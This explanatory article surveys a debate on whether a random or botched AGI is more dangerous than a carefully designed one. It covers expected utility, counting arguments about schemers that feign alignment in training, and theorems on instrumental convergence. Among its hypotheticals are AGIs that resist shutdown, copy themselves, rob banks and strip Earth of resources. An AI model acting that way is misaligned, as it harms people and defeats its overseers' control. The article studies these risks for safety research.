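# Is a botched or random artificial general intelligence more dangerous than a carefully designed one?

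## The question and where it came from

An artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Debates about its dangers mostly concern a system far better than people at that work, and they focus largely on the goal such a system would end up with.

The goal could be one that nobody chose with people in mind. Suppose engineers run a vast automated search for any program that solves hard problems, and the program that wins has the goal of making paperclips. That is a random AGI: a capable system whose goal its makers never aimed at human interests, so that writers on the subject treat it as a draw from the space of possible goals. (What counts as a draw depends on how one weights the possible goals.)

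A botched AGI is one whose makers tried to give it a good goal and failed. For example, they might want people to be happy but build a system that permanently implants an electrode in the pleasure centre of every brain. Brian Tomasik, in an essay on the subject at Reducing Suffering, calls a small failure a "near miss", meaning that the AGI's goals mostly match human values but are slightly wrong. A failure can also be so large that nobody could tell the result from a random AGI.

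If the goal is right, the system cures diseases and leaves people to run their own lives, as its makers intended. Writers in the 2000s and early 2010s called such an AGI a Friendly AI, or FAI.

A Friendly AI is the safest of the three if its makers have succeeded. People disagree about how the random and botched AGIs compare, and about whether anyone should try to build a Friendly AI if failing would produce a botched one.

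### Goals as numbers

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and an agent that chooses by it prefers outcomes with higher numbers. The number can be a count of paperclips or a score for human welfare, so "utility" here does not mean usefulness or pleasure.

Agents seldom know for certain what their actions will lead to, so they also need a rule for gambles. The standard one is expected utility: take each outcome that an action might have, multiply its number by its probability, and add up the results. In symbols,

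EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where a is the action, o runs over the possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome given the action, and U is the utility function. The agent takes whichever action has the highest sum.

The "paperclip maximizer" of the literature is an AGI whose utility function is the number of paperclips in existence. Suppose it has two plans. The first leaves a town standing and makes 1,000 paperclips for certain, so its expected utility is 1,000. The second melts the town down for metal, with an even chance of making 3,000 paperclips or none, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 3,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 1,500. The maximizer chooses the second plan. It is an indifferent AGI because its calculation gives no weight, positive or negative, to the people who lived in the town. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the Friendly AI effort, argued in an exchange published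 by Econlib (2016) that the maximizer does not hate you, but you are made of atoms that could be paperclips, and leaving you alive would mean fewer paperclips. His opponent in the exchange, the economist Bryan Caplan, agreed with him on this point.

Some utility functions have a maximum. For example, a function that gives 1 to every world in which a proof of a certain theorem exists and 0 to every other world can never exceed 1. A function that counts paperclips has no maximum, because one more paperclip always scores higher.

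The formula also helps to explain why many people in the field accept the orthogonality thesis, the claim that high intelligence can go with almost any goal. On this picture, intelligence is skill at estimating the probabilities and finding actions that score well, and U is separate from that skill. If human welfare replaces paperclips in U, the same skill serves the new goal. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to produce, so someone could accept it and still expect every AGI that anyone builds to be kind.

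### Two readings of each key word

"Carefully designed" may mean that the makers seriously tried to give the AGI a good goal, or that they succeeded. People easily confuse the two meanings. Defenders of careful design tend to picture a finished Friendly AI, while critics picture fallible programmers who haven't yet switched the AGI on.

"Dangerous" also has two parts, the probability of a catastrophe and its severity. For most technologies the distinction hardly affects the ranking, but here it might, because extinction is not necessarily the worst possible outcome. A future full of people (or other minds) who suffer and cannot die would strike many as worse than an empty one. This is known in the literature as a worse-than-extinction outcome.

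| "Carefully designed" means | "Dangerous" means | Which is more dangerous? |
|---|---|---|
| The design succeeded | A catastrophe is likely | The random or botched AGI, simply because of what "succeeded" means |
| The design succeeded | The catastrophe would be severe | The successful design has no catastrophe to compare, which leaves random against botched, and that is in dispute |
| The makers made a serious attempt | A catastrophe is likely | It depends on how often attempts succeed, and on how often an AGI built without one would leave people alone |
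| The makers made a serious attempt | The catastrophe would be severe | It depends on whether failed attempts tend to produce outcomes worse than extinction |

Multiplying probability by severity gives a single figure, and the two parts can pull it in opposite directions. Here is a case with invented numbers. Count human extinction as a loss of 1, and suppose that an AGI built with no attempt at a good goal causes extinction 95 times in 100. The expected loss is 0.95. Now suppose that a serious attempt ends in catastrophe only 60 times in 100, but that in 6 of those 60 the outcome is twenty times as bad as extinction. The expected loss is 0.54 × 1 + 0.06 × 20 = 1.74. The attempt is a good deal less likely to end badly and yet nearly twice as dangerous overall. If the worst outcomes are only five times as bad as extinction, the figure drops to 0.84 and the attempt is the safer course. The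 balance tips at a little under seven. (The sum leaves out whatever a success would be worth, which counts in favour of trying.)

Nobody has measured any of these quantities. The example only shows that two people can agree on every probability and still rank the options differently, because they disagree about how bad the bad outcomes are.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

The question developed among people connected with the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its researchers wanted a theory of Friendly AI to exist before anyone built an AGI. Ben Goertzel was trying to build one. The institute helped fund his open-source AGI project, OpenCog, in 2008, and for a time he held the title of Director of Research at the institute.

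In October 2010 Goertzel published an essay against what he called the institute's "Scary Idea". He described it as the idea that progress toward advanced AGI without a design for a provably non-dangerous one is highly likely to bring an involuntary end to the human race. He accepted that AGI carried serious risks and could, in the worst case, wipe out humanity, but he rejected the claim that this was "highly likely" without such a design. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) carries the full text.

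Goertzel complained that he had never seen the argument for the Scary Idea laid out, so he assembled one from things that people around the institute said. It has four premises:

- A mind pulled at random from the space of all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human-like values may soon drift into something with little respect for them.
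- Once an AGI reaches a certain level of intelligence, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely, meaning that it improves itself over and over and becomes enormously more intelligent, with little hope of anyone stopping it.
- A hard takeoff that starts from anything other than a provably Friendly design is highly likely to produce a system that does not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel granted that the conclusion followed from the premises. He found the premise about random minds reasonably plausible, though he was not convinced of it, and he agreed much less with the others. He thought human value had changed repeatedly over history and was fairly robust. He expected the path to an AGI capable of a hard takeoff to be somewhat gradual, and he doubted that a proof of safety was feasible for a machine with realistic computing resources. His alternative was to build early-stage systems such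 as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their ethics along with their cognition, and let humanity decide on the next step with better knowledge than anyone had in 2010.

Commenters on an earlier post about OpenCog had told Goertzel that they hoped his project would fail so that he would not kill everybody. He pointed out that anyone who fully accepted the Scary Idea should not work on practical AGI at all.

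Readers of LessWrong, a web forum close to the institute, debated the essay in a thread under its title, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). Much of the thread was about the orthogonality thesis, though nobody used the name. One reader thought it obvious that the space of possible minds contains every combination of intelligence and empathy. Another replied that beyond a certain point intelligence requires empathy, because a mind without it forgoes the gains of long cooperation with others and so does worse by its own standards. Critics asked what an AGI would gain by cooperating with beings who could do nothing it could not do for itself, and how much empathy the writer had for an E. coli bacterium. The writer answered that they had none, because one cannot cooperate with E. coli. A further comment turned from what is possible to what is likely. It granted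 that social animals may well need empathy to evolve high intelligence, but said this gives no reason to expect empathy in an engineered mind, or to expect an evolved mind to extend it to creatures with which it has no social history.

### A draft about nearly friendly AIs

Goertzel argued that AGI without a proof of friendliness was less dangerous than the institute thought. About a year and a half later, an unfinished LessWrong post, *The AI design space near the FAI*, went further and argued that pursuing friendliness might itself be the greater danger. The post appeared no later than 13 May 2012, and its pseudonymous author worked as a game developer.

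The author's central claim is that nearly friendly AIs can be more dangerous than AIs built with no attempt at friendliness. In one example, an AI that truly loves mankind concludes, through reasoning too long for any human to follow, that mankind should be put down like a sick old dog, and releases a virus that makes everyone intensely happy until they die. Another AI cuts people's brains apart to satisfy the slightly different desires of each hemisphere. A third "wireheads" everyone, stimulating their reward centres directly, because it has worked out that this is what they want. The author compares the designs close to a true Friendly AI to a minefield, and programmers to people looking for the mines by hitting the ground, because programmers cannot write even an autopilot that is safe on the first try.

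The other half of the draft plays down the danger from AIs that give mankind no special treatment. Evolution, the author wrote, had no trace of friendliness, yet it produced a species that keeps lists of endangered animals and signs treaties on whaling. The author argued that an indifferent AI would destroy humanity only if its self-improvement did not wreck it early on and it had no preference for keeping complex structures that it could never restore. It would also have to want substantial resources immediately, and be unwilling to give up even a small fraction of them or accept a short delay to spare mankind. The author concluded that the Friendly AI effort needed a better argument that it lowers the risk.

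A sympathetic reader restated the case more concisely. The reader argued that as designs approach a Friendly AI, they become potentially much worse for humanity than random AIs that just kill everyone. Coding mistakes, small conceptual errors and bad decisions under stress make it almost certain that people will build either a bad random AI or a monstrous near-Friendly one, even when they think their design is good. The reader concluded that pushing toward Friendly AI does not obviously help. Another reader objected to the middle step, arguing that humans are too unreliable to get that close to Friendly AI and are far more likely to build an AI that simply kills everyone. Someone else said that the draft's "nearly friendly" examples all sounded better than dying.

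The author then said the crux was that random AIs may be more likely than near misses to leave people alone. A critic answered that nearly all random AIs would kill us, because nearly all of them do things that take resources, and people are resources close to where the AI starts out and useful for its first steps toward the rest of the universe. Such an AI would have no interest in killing people for its own sake, but would find it slightly useful.

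The author replied that this took too much for granted. Goals may be bounded, and an AI could finish satisfying its curiosity about how the universe works. Other goals, such as enjoying nature or looking at fractals, leave nature in place. The AI might not be limited by raw matter either. The arrangement of matter could be more important than the amount, and a very fast computer gains little by spreading over a large volume because signals cannot travel faster than light.

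On the fractals, the next commenter wrote that people are at risk unless the AI's utility function has a maximum, since looking at a fractal probably gets better when every atom in the galaxy serves as a pixel. The maximum would also have to be rather low. Otherwise, the AI would put its immediate surroundings to other uses unless it discovered unlimited matter or energy.

The same commenter then said they finally understood why the author thought botched Friendly AIs were riskier than random ones, and cited Goertzel's point that nobody is trying to build a random AI. Whatever reaches AGI will probably have a built-in representation of humans and a tendency to interact with them. If near misses are dangerous because they concern themselves with people, the commenter asked, is any future AGI more likely to be destructive?

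In a partial answer, the author argued that an AI whose only goal is to help humans would, if a bug got into it, have the sole goal of "messing with humans". An AI that merely represents humans in some special way would be less frightening, though still frightening. The author also disputed the premise that nobody builds random minds, because growing a brain in a crude simulation of human development would be "pretty darn random". Another participant argued that human builders would give any AI values related to humans unless they deliberately avoided it, for instance by ordering the machine to leave people alone and build things out of Jupiter. The author disagreed, saying that most real AI work at the time, such as the brain-simulation project Blue Brain, was well outside the region around Friendly AI. The critic who had called people resources withdrew from the discussion, insisting that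 an indifferent entity would exterminate humanity for even a very slight convenience.

The draft reached a wider argument through a link in a LessWrong discussion of Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which held that even an AGI with a supposedly "Friendly" utility function would be extraordinarily dangerous. By the following year, the institute's own leadership was treating the matter as unsettled. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, who was running MIRI, listed strategic questions he wanted answered. They included how "worse-than-paperclipping" AIs are distributed around Friendly AIs in the space of possible minds, and how much extra work it would take, once someone could build an AGI, to get past the worse ones to a Friendly one. He said he expected to find out by trying to build the systems, not by philosophizing.

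## What a random goal is, and what counting possible goals can show

People in the 2012 thread argued about what "nearly all random AIs" would do without saying how one picks an AI at random. Arbital's *Random utility function*, an entry in an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote many of the pages on AI, gives an answer for goals. Take all the utility functions that someone could write down compactly in a formal language, and draw one according to some simple probability rule. In the entry's example, each utility function is a computer program that reads a description of an outcome and returns a number. The probability of drawing a function U is proportional to

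2^(−K(U))

where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. This length is the function's Kolmogorov complexity.

The powers of two come from choosing each bit of a program by flipping a fair coin. A particular 10-bit program comes up once in 2^10 = 1,024 attempts on average, and a particular 20-bit program about once in a million, so a goal that needs only 10 bits is 1,024 times as likely as one that needs 20. There are more 20-bit programs than 10-bit ones, which partly makes up for each one being less likely. But the probabilities of all programs can't add up to more than 1, so the combined probability of very long programs is small.

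Human values seem to need a long program. Suppose that a program for them, including everything people mean by friendship, fairness and a life worth living, needs 500 bits more than a program for paperclips (an invented number). By this standard, paperclips are then 2^500 times as likely, which is roughly a 3 followed by 150 zeros. But the number of extra bits depends on the programming language. In a language with a ready-made command for "what humans want", the program for human values would be short, and whether an AGI works in a language like that depends on how people build it.

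Arbital suggests that the formula would need to handle programs that never finish, give less weight to extremely simple programs, and exclude goals that are infeasible or physically impossible to pursue.

The definition excludes two other possible meanings of "random goal". The first is the goal of an agent picked at random from those that exist in the universe. Existing agents come from evolution or engineering, and a random animal on Earth probably wants food and mates. The second is a function that gives every outcome its own independent random number. No agent could pursue such a goal effectively, because it could learn nothing about one outcome from the value of a similar one.

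On this definition, the thesis that human value is complex becomes a claim about probability. If a superintelligence achieves the best result it can by a randomly drawn utility function, that result will almost certainly have next to no worth by human standards. Showing that the superintelligence would also kill people along the way requires a further argument about resources.

### A goal and its opposite

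Putting a minus sign in front of the result turns a program for "maximize human happiness" into one for "minimize human happiness". If the minus sign adds 3 bits to the program, the two goals differ in probability by a factor of at most 8, which is tiny compared with 2^500.

One LessWrong commenter claimed that, for builders who put no effort into choosing a utility function, a particular unfriendly AGI was as likely as a Friendly one. Another objected that this treats every point in the space of possible minds as equally likely, whatever the programmer intends. By that logic, someone trying to sort numbers by size is just as likely to write a program that sorts them by the sound of their names.

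The first commenter answered with an analogy. A programmer wants to sort numbers by size but doesn't know how, and tries things blindly until some sorting routine miraculously appears. That routine is unlikely to sort the numbers by the sound of their names, because the program would have to contain those names. But it is as likely to sort in descending order as in ascending order, because swapping "greater than" for "less than" turns one routine into the other, so the two are equally complex. The commenter said the two utility functions were paired in the same way.

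But the commenter granted that the prediction fails once somebody puts effort into the choice. A programmer who knows what the routine is for runs it on 3, 1, 2, sees 3, 2, 1 come out, and reverses the comparison. The two routines are still equally simple, but they are no longer equally probable, because only one passes the test.

If a goal of helping people is rare because people take many bits to describe, a goal of tormenting them is about as rare for the same reason. Nearly all of the probability falls on goals unrelated to people, so a random AGI is very likely to be indifferent to them, though it might still cause suffering as a by-product.

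### From "most" to "likely"

The argument from random goals to danger goes like this:

1. Of all possible goals, only a tiny share leave room for humans.
2. We have no good reason to expect an AGI's goal to come from that share.
3. So the AGI will very probably have a goal that leaves no room for humans.

This is called a counting argument. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a similar argument, called the "Anna Karenina principle", that there is only one way to specify an AI's goals correctly and many ways to get them wrong.

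In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges traces the argument through the writings of Yudkowsky and MIRI. In 2008 Yudkowsky asked readers to consider every mind that a trillion bits can specify. A claim that all of these minds have some property then has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them has it gets as many chances to be true. Gyges accepts this as a way of showing that strange minds are possible, but objects that later versions of the argument turn it into a forecast, such as the claim that an advanced AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours however people train it.

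Gyges thinks this repeats a mistake creationists make about proteins. They count the possible chains of amino acids, find that almost none of them work, and conclude that evolution could never have found one that does. But evolution modifies proteins that already work rather than picking whole proteins at random, and working proteins resemble each other (the ones for seeing red and green are about 96 percent similar). Gyges adds that in modern AI, a truly random draw is a large untrained neural network, which outputs nothing or white noise.

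A software developer had made much the same point years earlier, in the comments on a LessWrong draft called *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*. Random code nearly always crashes. Most programs that don't crash are trivial infinite loops, and after those come counting loops. The developer thought an AGI that works and improves itself without destroying itself was far from random, because it had passed a very demanding filter.

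This is right as far as it goes, but a filter changes the odds only if it treats the two kinds of goal differently. By Bayes' rule,

P(friendly | works) / P(unfriendly | works) = [P(friendly) / P(unfriendly)] × [P(works | friendly) / P(works | unfriendly)]

If a paperclip maximizer is as likely to work as a Friendly AI, the last fraction is 1 and the filter doesn't change the odds. Someone who accepts the orthogonality thesis might well expect the fraction to be near 1.

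The developer argued for a higher figure on the grounds that a mind needs some rule against self-harm if it is to improve itself without destroying itself. The simplest such rule would be broad and vague, and might cover harm to all life. The developer thought such an AI might kill the crew of a whaling ship but would otherwise do little damage. Another commenter replied that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to preserve itself, but nothing comparable gives it a reason to preserve other life. If anything, the commenter added, living things get in the way by making the world less predictable. The developer conceded that the self-harm argument was baseless speculation, but held that the argument for unfriendliness by default was no better.

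A deeper difficulty is that "most" depends on how you spread probability over the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a LessWrong post, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on a circle and a straight line drawn across the circle at random. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if you choose the line's two endpoints at random on the circle. It is 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if you choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. All three methods spread probability evenly over something, and nothing in the question determines which one to use.

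Goals raise the same problem. "Most possible goals" has no meaning until someone specifies how to weight them. Arbital's formula is one weighting, and it is sensible for someone who knows only that the goal has a short description. Nothing in the mathematics implies that an actual AI project picks goals that way.

### Belrose and Pope's parody

The best-known attack on counting arguments concerns "schemers", AIs that pretend to share their makers' aims during training while planning to gain power for aims of their own. Joe Carlsmith's report on schemers describes an argument that we should expect training to produce them. According to this argument, there are "more" possible schemers than honest AIs, because a schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still behave well in training to serve its plan, whereas an honest AI needs a fairly specific goal.

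Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered with a parody of the counting argument. A neural network has to compute something fairly specific to correctly answer questions it didn't see in training. A network that overfits, or merely memorizes its training examples, can give any answers at all to other questions. So there are "more" networks that overfit, and by the counting argument's logic we should expect to get one. But in practice, networks usually generalize to new examples fairly well.

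Their example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. It has 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 ways to pair each question with an answer. The network trained on 992 questions. About 10^430,096,561 of the pairings get all 992 right. The share of those that also get half of the remaining questions right was too small for their software to compute, yet the trained network did generalize to questions it had not seen.

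Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can overfit this badly, so the bad networks can't be left out of the count as impossible. Goldstein's team rewarded networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set, and got "poisoned" networks with almost perfect training scores that did no better than chance on new examples. These networks lay close to the good ones that ordinary training finds. In one illustration, ordinary training ended at 98.5 percent accuracy on new examples, in a region full of alternatives that scored below 53 percent.

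They blame the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every possible outcome the same probability when there's no reason to favour any. The rule works for dice because people make them to land evenly on their six faces. But it fails if you apply it to every angle at which a die could come to rest, since dice almost never balance on a corner. And if you divide the possibilities into "it happens" and "it doesn't", the rule gives any event a 50 percent chance.

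Belrose and Pope also reject the fallback argument that indifference may be legitimate for whatever is most fundamental in explaining a system, and that an AI's goal is fundamental in that way, like a slot into which training could put anything. They reply that "goal" is only a convenient description of patterns in behaviour, and that networks with a separate slot for goals would be inefficient. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Carlsmith wasn't persuaded about goals. He gives the example of buying a plane ticket to New York because he wants to go there, and he thinks an AI that reasoned as explicitly about its aims would have goals in a fairly full sense.

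### Counting programs instead of behaviours

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, thought the parody contained a basic mathematical mistake. It counts behaviours, and he thinks one should count the programs, or the settings of a network, that produce them. For example, if some data points lie on a straight line, following the line is one behaviour, and there are countless others that match the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere. But a huge number of programs draw that line, because adding any string of bits that the computer ignores to the shortest one makes another. When programs are counted, the line is the more likely result, as it is in practice. He therefore thinks the parody's failure is not evidence against a counting argument done properly.

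Steven Byrnes made a similar point about goals in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. "The goal is aardvark", "the goal is abacus" and so on make a far longer list than "the goal is helpfulness". Equivalently, the instruction "the goal is", followed by whatever random bits are in memory, is shorter than an instruction that names helpfulness. Byrnes sees these as two descriptions of the same fact, because a shorter instruction leaves more bits free to take any value. The coin flips in Arbital's example work the same way.

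Belrose replied that with this correction, the pessimists lose their easy premise. She could see why someone might think that more *behaviours* are schemer-like than honest, but the claim that more settings of a network produce schemers is empirical and could easily be false. She also doubted that conclusions about programs of every length apply to neural networks, because training searches through the settings of a network whose size is fixed in advance. Hubinger agreed that he had no airtight proof that deception was likely and said he was now more hopeful about experiments than theory.

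Part of this can be measured. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes a way to estimate how likely one is to get a network with a given behaviour by picking all its settings at random. The estimated probability was lower for poisoned networks of the kind Goldstein's team made than for networks that generalize well. That supports Hubinger's diagnosis of the parody, but it supports Belrose's reply just as much, because the answer had to be measured and the estimates are still rough. Nobody has done anything comparable for friendly and unfriendly goals in an AI of superhuman ability.

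### What the count is worth when evidence is scarce

Carlsmith had never put much weight on the strict counting argument. He favours a "hazy" version: there seem to be many ways training could produce a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously until someone explains why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope think this version also relies on the principle of indifference, though less openly.

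Carlsmith defended his counting argument with a story about a man called Bob, who ate out on Saturday in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If that's all you know, you should think it quite likely that he ate Chinese. Suppose you then learn that last week Bob could choose between a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room, and he played golf. Counting would have led you to guess wrong about his leisure, but that would be an odd reason to become confident that he avoids Chinese food. If you learn that he loves Mexican food and hates Chinese, you should ignore the count. Carlsmith accepts that knowledge of what training favours could overturn his argument in the same way, but he doesn't think the fact that networks generalize is that kind of knowledge, since a schemer pursues the same goal in training and afterwards.

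The parody shows that a count can be badly wrong, but I don't think it answers Bob, because it doesn't show that we should ignore a count when we have no other evidence. We usually do have other evidence, though, and even modest evidence about how a system came about can outweigh an enormous ratio.

In a May 2026 exchange under *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a commenter argued that Bertrand's paradox doesn't defeat the counting argument, because friendly goals are a tiny fraction under almost any weighting that doesn't have very specific information built in. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments and drew a comparison with DNA. Of all the possible DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, and most would produce a blob of brain tissue. Yet it's not very hard to set up a selection process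 that produces legs again and again. The author thinks nobody knows how hard it is to set one up for "don't kill us".

The commenter and the author disagreed less than it seemed. The commenter put the odds of a friendly outcome at 1 in 10^9999 for a random network, but guessed that training could raise them to around 50 percent, and said these were the first figures that came to mind. The commenter also agreed that almost all of the work lies in figuring out what training does. The author accepted that counting arguments should be treated as some evidence, and noted that Belrose and Pope might disagree.

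A weaker conclusion survives all of these objections. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) considers the claim that agents with most possible goals would tend to seek power. It takes this to suggest only that, before we deploy an AI, we shouldn't be *extremely* confident that it won't seek power, which is a much weaker claim than that it very probably will.

For a random AGI in the strict sense, the second premise of the counting argument is true by definition, because nobody chose the goal with humans in mind or checked it. The argument then depends entirely on the first premise. When people choose training data, test the results and throw away what they dislike, they are trying to make the second premise false, and the size of the space of possible goals is very little evidence of whether they'll succeed.

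## Why a goal with no maximum leads to the use of nearby resources

The critic in the 2012 thread who called people resources gave only the outline of an argument. Written out in full, it has six premises:

1. The AGI takes the actions that it expects to give the highest utility.
2. Its goal has no maximum within reach, so there is always a better outcome to aim for.
3. More matter and energy would let it reach better outcomes.
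4. It is able to take that matter and energy.
5. Nothing in its goal protects humans.
6. Earth is the nearest supply, and the AGI needs it to reach the rest.

If all six are true, the AGI uses the planet for its own purposes, including the land, water and sunlight that people need to survive.

### What each premise adds

The premise about expected utility connects what would be useful to the AGI with what it will do. Some systems have goals only in a loose sense. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves its programmers defined, so no amount of computing power would make it act outside the game to win. This is true of chess programs, but an AGI that runs a factory has to choose among actions in the physical world, and its search space already includes actions that affect the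 power grid.

If the goal has a maximum that the AGI can reach with what it already has, more resources add nothing (though people dispute whether it would then stop). If the maximum is out of reach, the AGI can still use more resources to get closer to it. For example, an AGI whose score is the fraction of the galaxy made of paperclips can never score above 1, but it can keep raising its score by turning more matter into paperclips.

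A goal can also lack a maximum and still give an AGI no use for matter. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Such goals are harder to find than one might expect, because even thinking takes energy and hardware. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, recall AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's example of a machine that is trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and might consume the Earth to build computers that search for proofs faster.

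Whether an AGI can take resources matters because otherwise it would have to trade for them. Some writers expect powerful AIs to behave well because they gain by cooperating. Suppose an AGI gets 10 units of energy a year by trading with farmers and could get 1,000 by covering their fields with solar panels. It will trade only as long as the farmers can stop it from covering the fields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept the case for cooperation only if the machine isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

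The premise that nothing protects humans describes indifference to them. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) compares this indifference to how he treats coffee beans. He cares little about their welfare and grinds them to powder every morning.

Earth's nearness mostly affects when an AGI would use the planet's resources. The physicist Frank Tipler claimed that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that sunlight may be easier to collect in the asteroid belt, but an AGI could go there and strip the Earth as well. It would refrain only if stripping the Earth used more resources than it yielded. They estimate that a square metre of land receives around 10^7 joules of sunlight a day, and that the living things on an average square metre contain around 10^8 joules of chemical energy, so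 burning the whole biosphere would yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. The land would be much more useful to an AGI than the bodies of the people on it, but taking the land would kill them too.

### Omohundro's chess robot

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the best-known early version of the argument in *The basic AI drives* (2008). He argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm, and that people will need to design them carefully to prevent it. His example is a chess-playing robot. Without special precautions, he wrote, it will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety.

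A later version on his website, Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), explains step by step why the robot would seek resources. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and money would buy it chess books and tutors, so it adopts the subgoals of getting more of both. It could do this by breaking into computers and robbing banks. It also prefers to get these resources early, so that it can use them for longer and keep others from using them first.

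The chess argument also applies to any other goal that computing power or money would help achieve. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this into a thesis called instrumental convergence. It holds that some intermediate aims, such as staying in existence and gaining resources, make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

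Omohundro's derivation relies on the same premises as the list above. If the robot only has to win one game against a beginner, it gains little from robbing a bank. If its utility function counts robbery as very bad, the money isn't worth the robbery. The words "without special precautions" cover this second case, so the claim is about what happens when designers leave such precautions out.

### A world divided into regions

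Benson-Tilsen and Soares, the second of whom worked at MIRI, wanted a mathematical version of Omohundro's claim. They imagined a universe of n regions, each in some state. At every step, an agent picks one action for each region. It also divides a pool of resources among the regions, and the actions it can take in a region depend on the resources it puts there. An action may use up, return or produce resources. A resource can be energy, matter or a technology that turns one kind of resource into another.

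When the last step is over, the agent's utility is a sum with one term for each region:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

where sᵢ is the final state of region i. The agent is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ has the same value for every state that the region could be in.

They call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it gives back the resources the agent puts in and also produces new ones. Solar panels are an example, because they eventually give back the energy used to make them.

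Now let u be the best total that the agent can achieve in all the other regions without any resources from region i. Their main theorem needs four conditions:

- The agent is indifferent to region i.
- Region i offers a cheap lunch, and the agent can start it with resources that its plan for the other regions leaves free.
- The cheap lunch supplies the resources which that plan needs, at the times when it needs them.
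- The plan achieves a total higher than u.

If all four conditions hold, every optimal strategy includes at least one action that extracts new resources from region i. A weaker theorem covers lunches that bring no benefit elsewhere. If such a lunch is compatible with an optimal strategy, some optimal strategy extracts resources from the region, because an indifferent agent loses nothing by doing so.

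A further theorem covers an agent that cares a little about the region. Let Δ be the difference in utility between the best and worst states of region i. If the plan's total is higher than u + Δ, the agent still takes from the region. Suppose an AGI can make 1,000 paperclips without Earth's resources and 1,200 with them. It will take from Earth if it is indifferent to Earth's condition, or if it values a flourishing Earth only 150 paperclips more than a ruined one. If it values the difference at 300 paperclips, the theorem no longer applies, and what the AGI does depends on the details.

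The theorem implies only that the agent extracts resources at least once, so felling a single tree would satisfy it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give an example closer to stripping a region, which they call the Bit Universe. Every region contains m bits, each of which is 0, 1 or X (disorder). At each step, the agent can burn one bit per region, which permanently turns a 0 or a 1 into an X and yields a unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region, and the human region has weight zero.

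If the other regions start out with at least m zeros between them, every optimal strategy burns all the bits in the human region except possibly one. This is because an agent that left two bits there could have done better. If a 0 remains in another region, the agent could have burned one of the two bits and used the energy to flip that 0. If no 0 remains there, the agent must have burned bits it cared about to get enough energy, and it would have done better to burn the human ones.

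Even if the human region has a positive weight, the agent turns as many of the region's bits into 1s as it can justify and burns the others, leaving at most one 0. If people live there and want a particular pattern of 0s and 1s, they lose it either way.

The proofs are short, and the authors say that readers who already find Omohundro's claim obvious will find the theorems trivial. Most of the work is in the assumptions:

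- There are finitely many regions, states, actions and resources.
- What happens in a region depends only on its current state and the agent's action there, so one region can affect another only through the agent's pool of resources.
- Utility is a sum over regions, and only the final state counts.
- Extra resources never get in the agent's way.
- The agent knows the result of every action and finds the best strategy there is.
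- The agent is separate from the world, so ordinary events in a region can't damage it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that assuming the agent finds the best strategy makes it more or less omniscient. They think a less perfect agent would still strip a region of its resources if it could work out how.

In *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, Mark Neyer (2022), who had worked on data-centre reliability at Google, objects to the assumption that the agent can't break. He points out that an actual AGI would run on chips that fail and would depend on people for spare parts, electricity and the trade routes that deliver them. He found it very hard to get a robot to plug optical cables back in reliably, whereas humans do it cheaply and repair themselves. An AGI that doesn't fully understand what keeps it running might therefore find it safest to look after the people around it.

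In the comments, Richard Ngo replied that this was a good argument against suddenly killing humans but not against gradually automating them away. Neyer welcomed the distinction and said that the AGI would then try to keep people alive until it could replace them. Another commenter, Aaro Salosensaari, pointed out that an AGI with a poor understanding of the economy might wreck it while trying to run chip factories more efficiently, which would be bad for people even if it was also bad for the AGI. The objection therefore makes it doubtful that an AGI could safely take everything at first, but it applies much less to an AGI that has built its own factories.

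### Agents that keep their options open

The theorem about regions starts from an agent whose utility function is already fixed. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) instead ask what most goals have in common.

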